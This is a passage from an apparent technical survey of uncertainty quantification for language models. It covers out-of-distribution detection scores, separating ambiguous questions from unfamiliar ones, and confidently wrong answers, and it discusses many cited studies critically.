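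In a second test, Li and colleagues measured what is lost by not knowing which features matter. They used the unfamiliar images to choose how many principal components (the directions in which the features vary most) to keep. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 0.10 on average. But components that helped with one unfamiliar dataset made detection worse on others, so the right ones can't be chosen in advance.

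Li and colleagues call the oracle's errors irreducible, but they are errors of a linear classifier on one layer's features. A nonlinear classifier might do better, and so might an earlier layer, as the RoBERTa test suggests. The oracle test also covers only images. The nearest equivalent for text is in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts*, where a classifier that only counts words, trained on both in-distribution and out-of-distribution text, scored between 0.97 and 1 on all 12 domain changes. Word counts are therefore enough to recognise those shifts when examples of both kinds of text are available for training.

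Li and colleagues make a separate argument against likelihood. Let familiar data follow a bell curve centred at 0 and unfamiliar data one centred at 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar data gives the same density to −2 as to 2, although −2 is far more likely to be familiar. Its AUROC works out at 0.86. A terrible model, centred far to the left of all the data, ranks larger numbers as less probable and gets 0.92, the best possible here. By Bayes' rule, the right score depends on a ratio:

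$$p(\text{OOD} \mid x) \propto \frac{p(x \mid \text{OOD})}{p(x)}$$

A model of the familiar data can't supply the numerator, which requires some idea of what unfamiliar data look like.

The relative Mahalanobis distance, as Ren and colleagues use it, estimates a ratio of this kind, with general web text standing in for the unfamiliar data. Li and colleagues found that a relative distance barely helped image transformers. The two results are compatible because the usual image version fits its background to the familiar data with the classes pooled, so it adds no outside information.

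Training with outside examples also has limits. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as an extra "unfamiliar" class. It recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar but not hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than cups. A background of web text may similarly not help detect unfamiliar text that is closer to the training data than to the rest of the web.

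Their language test uses BART, a pretrained transformer, fine-tuned on MNLI. On SNLI, the FPR@95 was between 0.950 and 0.957 for MSP, maximum logit, entropy and energy. On QNLI, a dataset built from questions and Wikipedia passages, it was between 0.826 and 0.884 in their table but above 0.92 in their text. A useless score would accept 95% of OOD inputs at the FPR@95 threshold, so these scores were useless on SNLI and only slightly better on QNLI.

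The SNLI result only weakly supports the argument. SNLI has the same three labels as MNLI, and its sentences come from image captions, so only the domain changes. Li and colleagues don't report BART's accuracy on SNLI, but the accuracy of the RoBERTa model in the table above fell just 4.4 points from MNLI to SNLI. If BART's drop was similar, its confidence was mostly justified.

QNLI is a better test because its task is to judge whether a passage answers a question. A question can't follow from a passage as a statement can, so a confident prediction of "follows" or "contradicts" would be unjustified, though "neutral" might be reasonable. But this test covers only scores based on the classifier's outputs, not perplexity, feature distance or disagreement. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts* excludes such changes of task because users usually know what a system is for.

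The general argument shows that training data alone can't guarantee detection. This applies to disagreement too, since Li and colleagues found that a Laplace posterior became less useful as data grew. But the argument doesn't show that a score will fail on a particular shift, so the table matches signals to shifts using experimental evidence, including the earlier sections' results on disagreement.

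| Shift | Signal with the best evidence | Signal that did poorly | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| New domain or style, same labels | Input perplexity, best on 11 of 12 pairs (*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts*) | MSP, often near chance when the classifier stays accurate | No consistent advantage (Ulmer and colleagues) |
| New classes from the same source | MSP, AUROC 0.79 and 0.89 (*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts*) | Input perplexity, 0.60 and 0.75 | 0.80 for BERT with dropout, against 0.88 for an ordinary LSTM (Ulmer and colleagues) |
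| New domain for a summariser or translator | Relative Mahalanobis distance, given a background corpus (Ren and colleagues) | Output perplexity | BLEUVar ranked translations well, but without a detection figure (Xiao and colleagues) |
| New language for a specialised translator | Divergence from uniform, 0.95, or Mahalanobis distance, 0.92 (Darrin and colleagues) | Output likelihood, 0.78 | BLEUVar clearly separated Dutch from German (Xiao and colleagues) |
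| Repeated phrases or small misleading edits | None reliable (*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts*) | Perplexity, as low as 0.045 | Not in the comparison |
| New task in a familiar format | None established by the QNLI test (Li and colleagues) | MSP, maximum logit, entropy and energy | Not in the comparison |

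## Telling unfamiliar inputs from ambiguous ones

A model can be uncertain about a familiar input if the input is ambiguous. Suppose the flight-booking assistant from the first section assigns a probability to each possible action. A customer writes "Book me a flight to San José", and the assistant assigns 50% each to searching for flights to California and searching for flights to Costa Rica. Another customer asks for a meal voucher, which its training didn't cover, and it assigns 50% each to changing a booking and issuing a refund. Both requests have a predictive entropy of 1 bit and a highest class probability of 50%, so these scores can't distinguish the first request, which needs a follow-up question, from the second, which needs a member of staff.

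Li and colleagues call this a confusion between label uncertainty and OOD uncertainty. Image classifiers have the same problem. A photograph of a computer on a desk can split a classifier's prediction between "computer" and "desk", even if the training set contains many examples of both.

Ambiguous inputs can make an entropy-based detector miss most OOD inputs even when its AUROC looks respectable. Suppose 30% of familiar inputs are ambiguous and their entropy scores have the same distribution as those of OOD inputs, while clear familiar inputs always score lower. The AUROC is then $0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.85$. But a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs accepts all the clear ones and five sixths of the ambiguous ones, so it also accepts five sixths of the OOD inputs, which gives an FPR@95 of 0.83.

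### What mutual information needs

Mutual information should separate the two requests, because it is high only when the sampled models' predictions differ. This requires their predictions to differ on unfamiliar inputs, which we have seen isn't guaranteed. On ambiguous inputs, each sampled model also has to spread its own prediction over the valid answers.

Many current language models don't meet the second condition. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2026) tested Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with and without instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests. The instruction-tuned versions had almost no entropy on most questions, even when several answers were valid.

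Each sampled version of such a model may put nearly all its probability on one answer. If some versions favor California and others Costa Rica, the mutual information is high and a familiar request is mistaken for an unfamiliar one. If they all favor California, the uncertainty scores don't show that the request is ambiguous.

### Why uncertainty scores work when there is one right answer

Tomov and colleagues explain why uncertainty scores do well on ordinary question-answering tests. Let $p^*$ be the true distribution over answers and $p$ the model's distribution, with answers that mean the same counted as one. Then:

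$$\underbrace{\mathrm{CE}(p^*, p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{H(p^*)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,p)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The left side is the cross-entropy between the two distributions. Tomov and colleagues call the last term epistemic uncertainty, but it differs from the Bayesian quantity of that name. Their term measures how wrong the prediction is, so computing it requires knowing $p^*$. Mutual information, used here to estimate this error, requires only the sampled models.

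When a question has one right answer $y^*$, the aleatoric term is zero and the error is $-\log p(y^*)$. High entropy then guarantees a large error. With two possible answers and an entropy of 1 bit, each answer has probability 50%, so the error is 1 bit whichever is right. The same holds for high mutual information, because mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the averaged prediction.

Low entropy can't guarantee a small error, because the model may be confidently wrong. But confident mistakes are expensive. Giving 99% to a wrong answer costs at least 6.6 bits, so a model with a low average loss can't do it often. If the average loss is 0.3 bits and the model is this confident on 80% of questions, at least 94% of its confident answers must be right:

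$$1 - \frac{0.3}{6.6 \times 0.8} \approx 0.94$$

This second guarantee depends on the model's average loss on the questions it receives, which may be much higher for unfamiliar text. If the average loss is 3 bits and the share of confident answers stays the same, the guarantee falls to about 43%. So even when every question has exactly one answer, low entropy is weak evidence that an answer to an unfamiliar question is right.

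### Why they fail when there are several

Once several answers can be valid, neither guarantee holds. If the assistant's 50/50 prediction for San José matches how often customers mean each city, its error is zero, but if every customer who writes this means Costa Rica, the error is 1 bit. The prediction is identical in both cases, so no score computed from it alone can distinguish the two cases. Tomov and colleagues prove this for any prediction and any such score.

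They also give a counterexample for ensembles in which each member is certain of a different answer and the true distribution is uniform over those answers. The mutual information is as high as it can be, yet the averaged prediction matches the true distribution exactly.

This example shows that mutual information doesn't measure the error of the ensemble's average. It is a weaker objection to using mutual information as a sign of missing knowledge, because every member of the ensemble is badly wrong by itself. If a model can represent the even split, then with enough examples its posterior would concentrate on the correct distribution, and the mutual information would fall to zero. Before that, high disagreement would correctly indicate that the sampled models hadn't yet learned the split.

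### Reference answers from Wikipedia

To test the theory, Tomov and colleagues needed questions with a known distribution over answers. They took two sets of questions with several answers, MAQA and AmbigQA, and estimated $p^*$ by counting how often English Wikipedia mentions each answer together with the question's keywords. A second model checked that the passages stated the fact. For a question asking for one princess in *Frozen*, they counted 188 mentions of Elsa and 91 of Anna, so the reference distribution is 67% Elsa and 33% Anna. The new datasets, MAQA* and AmbigQA*, have 468 and 2,553 questions. Counts from two other large corpora gave similar distributions.

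The measure of success is the chance that, of two questions, the one with the higher uncertainty score also has the larger error, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table gives the range across six models. The questions with only one answer come from TriviaQA.

| Score | TriviaQA | MAQA* | AmbigQA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Probability of the best answer | 0.69–0.79 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.56–0.64 |
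| Iterative prompting | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Small network reading the hidden layers | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |
| Mutual information of an ensemble | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

Iterative prompting puts a wrong answer into the prompt and measures how much the model's response changes. It was designed for questions with several answers, but it did no better than semantic entropy. Tomov and colleagues describe the results as close to random. That description fits MAQA* well, but several scores on AmbigQA* are clearly better than guessing, partly because many of its questions have nearly all their probability on one answer.

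The ensemble consists of three different language models (Llama, Gemma and Qwen) rather than samples from one model's posterior, so its failure doesn't show how dropout or a Bayesian adapter would behave on the same questions.

The reference distributions are also open to question. One question in MAQA* asks for an essential component of the fire triangle, and the Wikipedia counts make heat, fuel and oxygen about equally likely. A model that always answers "oxygen" is always right. But Tomov and colleagues assign a probability of 0.01 to answers missing from the model's samples, so this model's error would be just over 3 bits. A model that gave the only correct answer to another question a probability of 11% would have the same error. Semantic entropy would be zero for the "oxygen" model, and the test would count this as a failure to detect a large error. Some of the poor results may therefore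 come from treating a consistent choice among correct answers as ignorance.

Increasing Gemma 3's size from 1 billion to 27 billion weights raised semantic entropy's score on TriviaQA from 0.78 to 0.93 but lowered it on MAQA* from 0.69 to 0.52. Tomov and colleagues suggest that the small model often hasn't learned any of the correct answers and produces arbitrary ones, so high entropy does indicate a lack of knowledge. The large model has learned more of the answers, so a spread in its output is more likely to reflect real variety among them. Unfamiliar questions might make a large model behave more like the small one, but the experiment doesn't test this.

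Simulated data avoid the problem of estimating $p^*$. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang et al., 2026) uses short memos about imaginary paper submissions, company loans and possible leaks by AI agents. A fixed rule decides each outcome, but the memo leaves out some of the facts that the rule uses. Summing over the hidden facts gives the exact probability of the outcome, such as 0.86 that a particular paper is accepted. This allows a direct check of whether a model represents uncertainty that no reader of the memo could remove, which is the second condition for mutual information. Testing unfamiliarity would need a further step, such as changing the rule or the kind of memo after training.

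### The same question in three versions

Goloburda and colleagues separate two easily confused kinds of ambiguity. A question can be clear and have several valid answers, or it can leave out something the reader needs to know. They built 539 triplets of related questions, which GPT-5 drafted and people checked and edited. The first question in each triplet has one correct answer. The second asks for any one item from a list, such as one of the two main factions in the English Civil War. The third is the first with a key detail removed, for example "that region" in place of a named region.

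They tested 16 uncertainty scores on five models. The table shows the prediction-rejection ratio for four of the scores, averaged over the models. For a question with a missing detail, only a request for clarification or a refusal to answer counts as correct.

| Score | One answer | Several valid answers | One answer, plus missing details | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the output | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
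| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

Semantic density measures how much of the sampled answers' probability belongs to answers close in meaning to the model's main answer. It was the best of the 16 scores on questions with one answer, but did worse than semantic entropy in every other setting. On average, all 16 scores got worse when Goloburda and colleagues added either kind of ambiguity.

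The results differ greatly between models. For semantic entropy on questions with several valid answers, the ratio rose from 0.611 to 0.640 on Llama 3.1 8B and barely changed on Qwen 2.5 14B. Removing the three smaller models from the averages shows that the mean ratio for the two strongest, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1, fell from about 0.60 to about 0.25. This agrees with the effect of size on MAQA*. However, GPT-4.1 got only 28 of the single-answer questions and 44 of the others wrong, so its ratio depends on how the score ranks a few dozen mistakes.

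### Too much uncertainty and too little

The two kinds of ambiguity distort the scores in opposite directions. Suppose a question has eight equally good answers. A model that has learned all eight may give each a probability of 12.5%, so any of them would have a negative log-probability of 3 bits. The only correct answer to another question gets the same score if the model gives it 12.5%. Scores that compare sampled answers have the same problem. As in the example of Saturn's moons, variety among correct answers raises the score and can cause a false alarm.

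When a question is missing a detail, the model may instead choose one reading and answer as if the question were clear, so its samples agree and have high probability. Goloburda and colleagues found that such questions got lower uncertainty scores than clear questions that the model answered wrongly. Removing the detail may still have raised a question's score, but not enough to distinguish ambiguous questions from clear ones answered wrongly.

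The models almost never asked what the user meant. Gemma, GPT-4.1 and the larger Llama never did so in 539 questions, and the highest rate was 3.5%. Goloburda and colleagues present this as how the models behave without special instructions. But their prompt tells the model to provide only the answer, in one sentence with no extra text, which discourages clarifying questions. The low rates may therefore be weaker evidence of how these models behave in normal conversation.

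### What carries over to unfamiliar text

None of these experiments tests distribution shift. The questions cover films, history and geography in ordinary English, and the models probably saw many similar ones in pretraining. When a model answers incorrectly, it lacks a fact, but the question itself may be familiar. A model may also handle an OOD input well, as the film-review classifier did with business reviews. The figures above therefore don't measure how many unfamiliar inputs a detector would catch.

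The proof about single predictions also applies to unfamiliar inputs, because it doesn't depend on where the error comes from. If a familiar question with two valid answers and an unfamiliar question produce the same probabilities, no formula applied to those probabilities can tell the two questions apart. Any detector that flags a spread of meanings will also raise false alarms on questions with several valid answers. BLEUVar would raise them too if the sampled models chose different valid answers.

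Signals that don't depend on the answer are less affected by this problem. The San José request is short and ordinary, so a language model trained on booking requests should give it a low perplexity, and its features should lie close to those of other requests. Perplexity and feature distance can therefore help identify ambiguity by showing that the text is familiar. But they have the weaknesses described in the previous section, and an input can be both unfamiliar and ambiguous. A direct test would use clear and ambiguous questions from both familiar and unfamiliar domains.

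### Adding an ambiguity estimate

One remedy is to estimate ambiguity separately and use it when interpreting the uncertainty score. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, train one small network to predict the probability $\hat a$ that a question is ambiguous. Two further networks predict whether the answer is wrong, one specialised in ambiguous questions ($E_a$) and the other in unambiguous ones ($E_u$). The final prediction mixes them:

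$$\hat c = (1 - \hat a)\,E_u(x) + \hat a\,E_a(x)$$

Here $x$ contains one or more uncertainty scores. The same semantic entropy can then mean a high risk of error on a clear question but a lower one on an ambiguous question.

With Qwen3-14B, this raised the prediction-rejection ratio of semantic entropy from 0.421 to 0.513 on AmbigQA and from 0.641 to 0.759 on TriviaQA. The gain was much smaller when the network already had all six uncertainty scores, from 0.555 to 0.571 on AmbigQA. For both datasets, Staliūnaitė and colleagues chose settings on the same validation data they used to report results, so the figures are probably somewhat optimistic.

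It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from information about ambiguity. The ambiguity predictions were poor, with AUROCs between 0.61 and 0.73, yet they often helped more than the true labels. On TriviaQA, they raised the ratio for iterative prompting from 0.204 to 0.568, while with the true labels it was 0.196. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a continuous probability is more informative than a yes/no label. The predicted value may instead carry information from other features that indicate errors directly. If so, the network may predict errors better without having separated the two kinds of uncertainty.

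### Comparing readings instead of answers

A second remedy starts by listing what the question could mean. In an earlier method, clarification ensembling, a language model writes several clarified versions $c$ of the input $x$ and answers each one. The estimate of ambiguity is:

$$I(y; c \mid x) = H(y \mid x) - \mathbb{E}_c\big[H(y \mid x, c)\big]$$

This has the same form as the mutual information between the answer and the weights, but here the clarification varies and the weights stay fixed, so disagreement indicates ambiguity rather than missing knowledge. The last term is the uncertainty that remains after clarification.

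Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Answers to Interpretations* that the answers are unnecessary and can mislead. If a model has learned only when the American version of *The Office* ended, it may give that date for the British version too, which hides the ambiguity. Two wordings of the same clarification may get different answers, which suggests ambiguity where there is none. Their method groups the clarifications by meaning and computes the entropy over the groups. It can also prompt the model to estimate how likely each reading is.

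They tested it on text questions, questions about images and requests for database queries. Its average AUROC for detecting ambiguity was 0.633, against 0.609 for the best method that uses answers. Most of the advantage came from the database queries, where one reading can have many correct answers. On AmbigQA the two approaches were almost equal, at 0.670 and 0.667. The saving in computation was clearer, since the new method used between 1/26 and 1/4 as many output tokens.

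Nahum and colleagues also report that their ambiguity estimate is less correlated with an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, significantly in 62% of the settings. They take this as evidence that their method separates the two more cleanly. But a noisier estimate would be less correlated with everything, so the AUROC is better evidence.

The method doesn't cover clear questions that have several valid answers. It also relies on a language model to list the possible readings of an input, and the model may fail to do this on unfamiliar text. If the model hasn't learned that a legal term has two meanings, it can't list both, so an ambiguous contract clause would look clear. The paper acknowledges that the model may miss some readings and invent others.

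### Finding the ambiguous words

A user who knows only that a request is ambiguous doesn't know what to change. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (Lee, Yoon and Lee, 2026) divides the ambiguity among phrases in the input. A language model picks out the ambiguous phrases and writes possible clarifications for each. The value $v$ of a set of phrases is how much clarifying them reduces the answer's entropy on average. Each phrase's share is its Shapley value, the average reduction it adds across all possible orders of clarifying the phrases.

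Suppose clarifying only the first of two phrases removes 0.2 bits of uncertainty, clarifying only the second removes 0.1 bits, and clarifying both removes 0.6 bits. The first phrase removes 0.2 bits if clarified first and 0.5 if clarified second, so its share is the average, 0.35. The second removes 0.1 or 0.4 bits, so its share is 0.25. The shares add up to the full 0.6 bits. Counting only what each phrase removes when clarified second would give 0.5 and 0.4, which add up to 0.9 bits, more than the total removed.

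Lee and colleagues explain why phrases need this treatment using a sentence about a man in a suit who walks into a bank. If we learn that he is a robber, "bank" can no longer mean a riverbank. But their method generates clarifications for each phrase independently, so the calculation still includes the combination of a robber and a riverbank. The method captures cases where two clarifications are more useful together, but not cases like this one, where one clarification makes the other unnecessary.

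With GPT-4 on AmbigQA, the method detected ambiguous questions with an AUROC of 0.658, compared with 0.607 for clarification ensembling. With GPT-5.4 mini generating and grouping the answers, it scored slightly lower than clarification ensembling, 0.636 against 0.646. Its advantage was much larger on AmbiEnt, a set of ambiguous sentence pairs, where it scored 0.777 against 0.554.

Lee and colleagues then gave the results to a language model that played the user and rewrote the question. With scores for individual phrases, the model changed 5.5 words on average and reduced the entropy by 0.039. With only a semantic entropy score for the whole question, it changed 6.5 words and reduced the entropy by 0.033. These differences are small, and a real user would know what they had meant to ask.

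### Choosing what to do

With a single uncertainty score, a system can only decide whether to answer or stop, but different causes of uncertainty need different responses. Goloburda and colleagues recommend asking for clarification when the question lacks a detail, and looking up the facts or declining to answer when the model lacks knowledge. If several answers are valid, the system can give any of them. The table applies this to the booking assistant and adds unfamiliar requests.

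| Cause | Example | Action | Available evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request has two readings | "Book me a flight to San José" | Ask which one the customer means | Spread over readings, or the share of each phrase |
| Several answers are valid | "Suggest somewhere warm in January" | Give any valid answer | Familiar text and a single reading, but varied answers |
| The model lacks a fact | A question about an obscure baggage rule | Look it up, or decline to answer | Semantic entropy, if there is only one right answer |
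| The request is unfamiliar | A request for a meal voucher | Refer the customer to a person | Perplexity, feature distance or disagreement, depending on the shift |

The second and third rows are the hardest to tell apart, because varied answers to a clear question can mean that the model has learned several correct answers or none. Checking a few of the sampled answers against a reliable source may show which is true. If that isn't possible and a wrong answer would have serious consequences, it is safer to assume that the model hasn't learned a correct answer.

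Methods for detecting ambiguity are still weak, with AUROCs mostly between 0.6 and 0.8, so a system that relies on them will often choose the wrong action. A needless clarifying question takes the customer a few seconds to answer, but giving "any valid answer" to an unfamiliar request could put someone on the wrong flight. The customer's reply also provides new evidence. If the customer replies "Costa Rica" and the sampled models then predict the same action, the original uncertainty probably came from the wording. If their predictions still differ, another clarifying question is unlikely to help, and the assistant should pass the request to a person.

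## Errors the model makes with confidence

A confident error is a wrong answer to which the model assigns low uncertainty. It can occur on both familiar and unfamiliar text. For example, after a customer replies "Costa Rica" to a booking assistant, all the sampled versions of the model may choose the same wrong flight. An uncertainty score measures how spread out the predictions are, so a low score can't rule out an error of this kind.

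### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

A model can answer an unfamiliar input correctly and a familiar one incorrectly. The table shows the four combinations of familiarity and correctness for a sentiment classifier trained on film reviews.

| Input and answer | Example | Effect of a low score | Effect of a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, right | "A moving film with a superb cast", labelled positive | The correct answer goes through | False alarm |
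| Familiar, wrong | "Wonderful, another three-hour film about a lighthouse", labelled positive despite the sarcasm | The detector rightly treats the text as familiar but lets the error through | The detector stops the error, but an OOD test counts a false alarm |
| Unfamiliar, right | "The last chapter is beautiful", labelled positive | The correct answer goes through, but an OOD test counts a miss | The detector recognises unfamiliar text but blocks a correct answer |
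| Unfamiliar, wrong | "This vacuum cleaner sucks up everything", labelled negative | The detector misses both the unfamiliar text and the error | The detector catches both |

Even a perfect OOD detector can leave most errors in place. Suppose 900 of 1,000 inputs are familiar, and the classifier is right on 95% of these and on 70% of the other 100. It makes 45 errors on familiar text and 30 on unfamiliar text. Rejecting all the unfamiliar inputs removes 30 of the 75 errors, along with 70 correct answers. Accuracy rises from 92.5% on all inputs to 95% on the familiar ones, but 60% of the errors remain.

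### When every sampled model makes the same mistake

Averaging over sampled weights reduces error only where the samples differ. For a yes/no question, let $f_m$ be the probability that sampled model $m$ gives to "yes", and $\bar f$ the average over all $M$ models. Let $y$ be 1 if "yes" is correct and 0 otherwise. Then:

$$(\bar f - y)^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(f_m - y)^2 - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(f_m - \bar f)^2$$

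The squared error of the averaged prediction equals the average squared error of the individual models minus the variance of their predictions, so averaging reduces error only to the extent that the models disagree.

Suppose the correct answer is "yes". If half the models give it 90% and half give it 10%, their average squared error is 0.41 and the variance of their predictions is 0.16, so the averaged prediction has a squared error of 0.41 − 0.16 = 0.25. If all of them give it 10%, the squared error is 0.81 both before and after averaging, and the variance is zero, so it can't flag the error.

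False training data is one cause of such shared mistakes. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, note that large corpora often contain many factual errors, which models can reproduce. Suppose 95% of the training texts that date a certain battle give the same wrong year, and the rest give the right one. With enough of these texts, every sampled model will assign the wrong year a probability of about 95%. The predictive entropy is then 0.29 bits, and the mutual information is close to zero. Adding more texts with the same mistake makes the models agree even more closely.

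Accurate but one-sided training data can also lead to confident errors. In film reviews, "sucks" is nearly always a complaint, so weights that fit the reviews well will treat the word as strongly negative. Every sampled classifier may then misread a vacuum cleaner review in which "sucks" is praise. The HANS sentence pairs test for a similar shortcut, relying on words that the two sentences share. Other rules might fit the training data equally well, but the samples won't disagree if the prior and the training procedure favour the same shortcut in all of them.

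### Training that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that a language model would make errors even if its training data contained none. They start with a classification task in which half the examples are valid statements from the training distribution and half are randomly chosen errors. Any language model can act as a classifier here, by accepting a statement if its probability is greater than one divided by the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that:

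$$\mathrm{err} \geq 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\text{class}} - \frac{|\mathcal V|}{|\mathcal E|} - \delta$$

Here $\mathrm{err}$ is the share of errors in the text the model generates and $\mathrm{err}_{\text{class}}$ is its error rate as a classifier. $|\mathcal V|$ and $|\mathcal E|$ are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration at the threshold. When erroneous statements far outnumber valid ones, a well-calibrated model that can't recognise the erroneous ones must therefore generate some.

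No pattern lets a model work out a person's birthday. For facts of this kind, the lower bound on the error rate depends on the share that appear only once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts do, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model (one that has had only pretraining) to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The full theorem subtracts correction terms. With 364 wrong dates per person and perfect calibration, these reduce the guaranteed error rate to about 8% for a million training examples and 18% for a hundred million.

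These errors need not be confident in the sense used here. A calibrated model that has learned nothing about someone's birthday should give each date a probability of about 1/365, so its distribution over dates has an entropy of about 8.5 bits. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. A reader might believe any one of these answers, but comparing them would show that the model was guessing.

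The second half of the argument explains why models keep guessing after pretraining. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with probability $p$ of being correct has an expected score of $p$, so abstaining is never the best response, even when the best guess has only a 1/365 chance. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for "I don't know". They propose stating a confidence target $t$ in the instructions and subtracting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. The expected score is then:

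$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

This is positive exactly when $p > t$, so answering is worthwhile only above the target. With a target of 0.75, the penalty is 3 points, which the paper misprints as 2.

The proof identifies the best-scoring response, but it doesn't measure how many of today's errors come from optimising for such scores. It also doesn't show that training removes the underlying uncertainty, since a model can answer every question and still give different answers when asked the same one again. These guesses would become confident errors if further training concentrated the probability on one of them. The instruction-tuned models in the previous section give some reason to suspect this, because they had almost no entropy even on questions with several valid answers.

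### Wrong answers to questions the model can answer

A model that answers a question correctly may get it wrong when the surrounding prompt changes. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for cases where the model is also confident in the wrong answer. They used base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, and repeated some tests on Gemma 2 27B. The questions came from two similar datasets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

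The model counts as knowing the answer to a question if its answer matches the reference exactly on all six attempts, each with three solved examples in the prompt. On the first attempt the model always picks the most probable token, and on the other five it samples.

They then put a short paragraph before the question. In one version, a child asks for help with a school project. In the other, two students, Alice and Bob, face a hard test that Bob only needs to pass, and the text contains deliberate spelling mistakes. Most answers stayed correct. With the child's paragraph, Mistral got 691 (3.5%) of about 19,600 TriviaQA questions wrong, although it had passed the knowledge test on all of them.

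The researchers measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between that probability and the next highest, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones in a sample with equal numbers of both. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers counted as certain. Instruction tuning seems to make the problem worse. About 20% of Mistral's errors had a probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the instruction-tuned version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9.

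The paper prints six errors as examples of high certainty, but "certain" is relative here, since one of them has a probability of only 0.31. At least two of the six also aren't clearly errors. On who played the mother in *Lost in Space*, the reference answer is June Lockhart and the supposed error is Molly Parker, but each played her in a different version of the series. Another supposed error is "species richness" as the name for the number of species in an area. The true share of confident errors may therefore be lower than the paper reports.

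Even at face value, the figures are consistent with most confident answers being correct. A fifth of Mistral's 691 errors is about 140. If half of its 18,916 correct answers also passed the threshold, fewer than 1.5% of the confident answers would be wrong. The error rate would probably be higher on ordinary questions, because the model had already answered each of these correctly six times.

The confident errors recur more often than chance would predict. With Llama on TriviaQA, the sets of confident errors under the two paragraphs overlapped by 27%, compared with less than 4% for random sets of errors of the same size. But the least certain errors also overlapped by 18%, so much of this consistency isn't specific to confident errors.

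Simhi and colleagues also tested whether a model could avoid these errors by abstaining when it is uncertain, as measured by first-token probability, predictive entropy or the variety of its sampled answers. All three measures missed a substantial share of the errors, and variety did worst. A stricter threshold would stop more errors but also reject more correct answers. All three measures use one fixed set of weights. Sampling the weights might help if the added paragraph caused errors in only some of the sampled models, but they didn't test this.

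### Knowledge and certainty as separate axes

*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, sorts errors by whether the model has learned the answer and whether it is certain. The models answered about two thirds of the TriviaQA questions correctly on all six attempts, about 30% on none, and fewer than 6% on only some.

The researchers tested the knowledge axis by changing the models' activations. They averaged the activations for right answers and for wrong ones, then added a multiple of the difference at 48 attention heads. This adds no new facts, so it should help mainly when the model already knows the answer. On TriviaQA, it corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known questions and 5% to 7% on unknown ones. The gap supports the distinction between known and unknown questions, although most errors on known questions remained.

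Changing the prompt caused errors on 4% to 6% of the known TriviaQA questions and 7% to 14% of the known Natural Questions, even when the prompt demanded accuracy. After one such instruction, Llama changed its answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox. It isn't clear that the prompts' content mattered much, because Gemma's error rate on TriviaQA was between 3.7% and 4.2% for all four kinds of prompt, from realistic requests to the story of Alice and Bob. The new prompts also had one solved example instead of three, which may explain some of the errors.

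In *HACK*, 9% to 43% of the errors on known questions were confident. The paper introduces a score for the share of these confident errors that a method catches. Uncertainty-based methods did well on errors in general but poorly on this score. The poor scores follow almost by definition, because the researchers selected these errors for their low uncertainty.

Linear probes are simple classifiers, trained here on the model's hidden layers to separate right answers from wrong ones. They caught confident errors almost as well as errors in general. The hidden layers therefore seem to contain information about mistakes that is missing from the output uncertainty.

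Both papers measure confident errors only on questions that the models can answer, which leaves out mistakes learned from false training data. Kim, Gal and colleagues (*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, 2026) instead start from wrong answers and try to correct them without adding information. They use 30 paraphrases of each question, several instructions and five sampling settings. If any combination produces the right answer, they call the error a semantic illusion. If none does, they call it a confabulation when the model never expresses doubt, and expressed uncertainty when it sometimes does.

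They then re-tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting errors on a Gemma and a Llama model. Detectors gave higher scores to expressed uncertainty than to either kind of confident error, so they were best at flagging cases where the model may already have expressed doubt. Confabulations were the hardest errors to correct, even with outside knowledge. Signals from hidden layers were more useful than signals from the output for detecting confabulations, which fits the result for probes in *HACK*.

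"Confident" has a weaker meaning in this study, because it only requires that the model doesn't express doubt in words. Repeated samples might still differ. Some of the semantic illusions may also be lucky guesses, since for the median one, Gemma answered only 17% of the paraphrases correctly and Llama only 13%.

### Consistency and correctness

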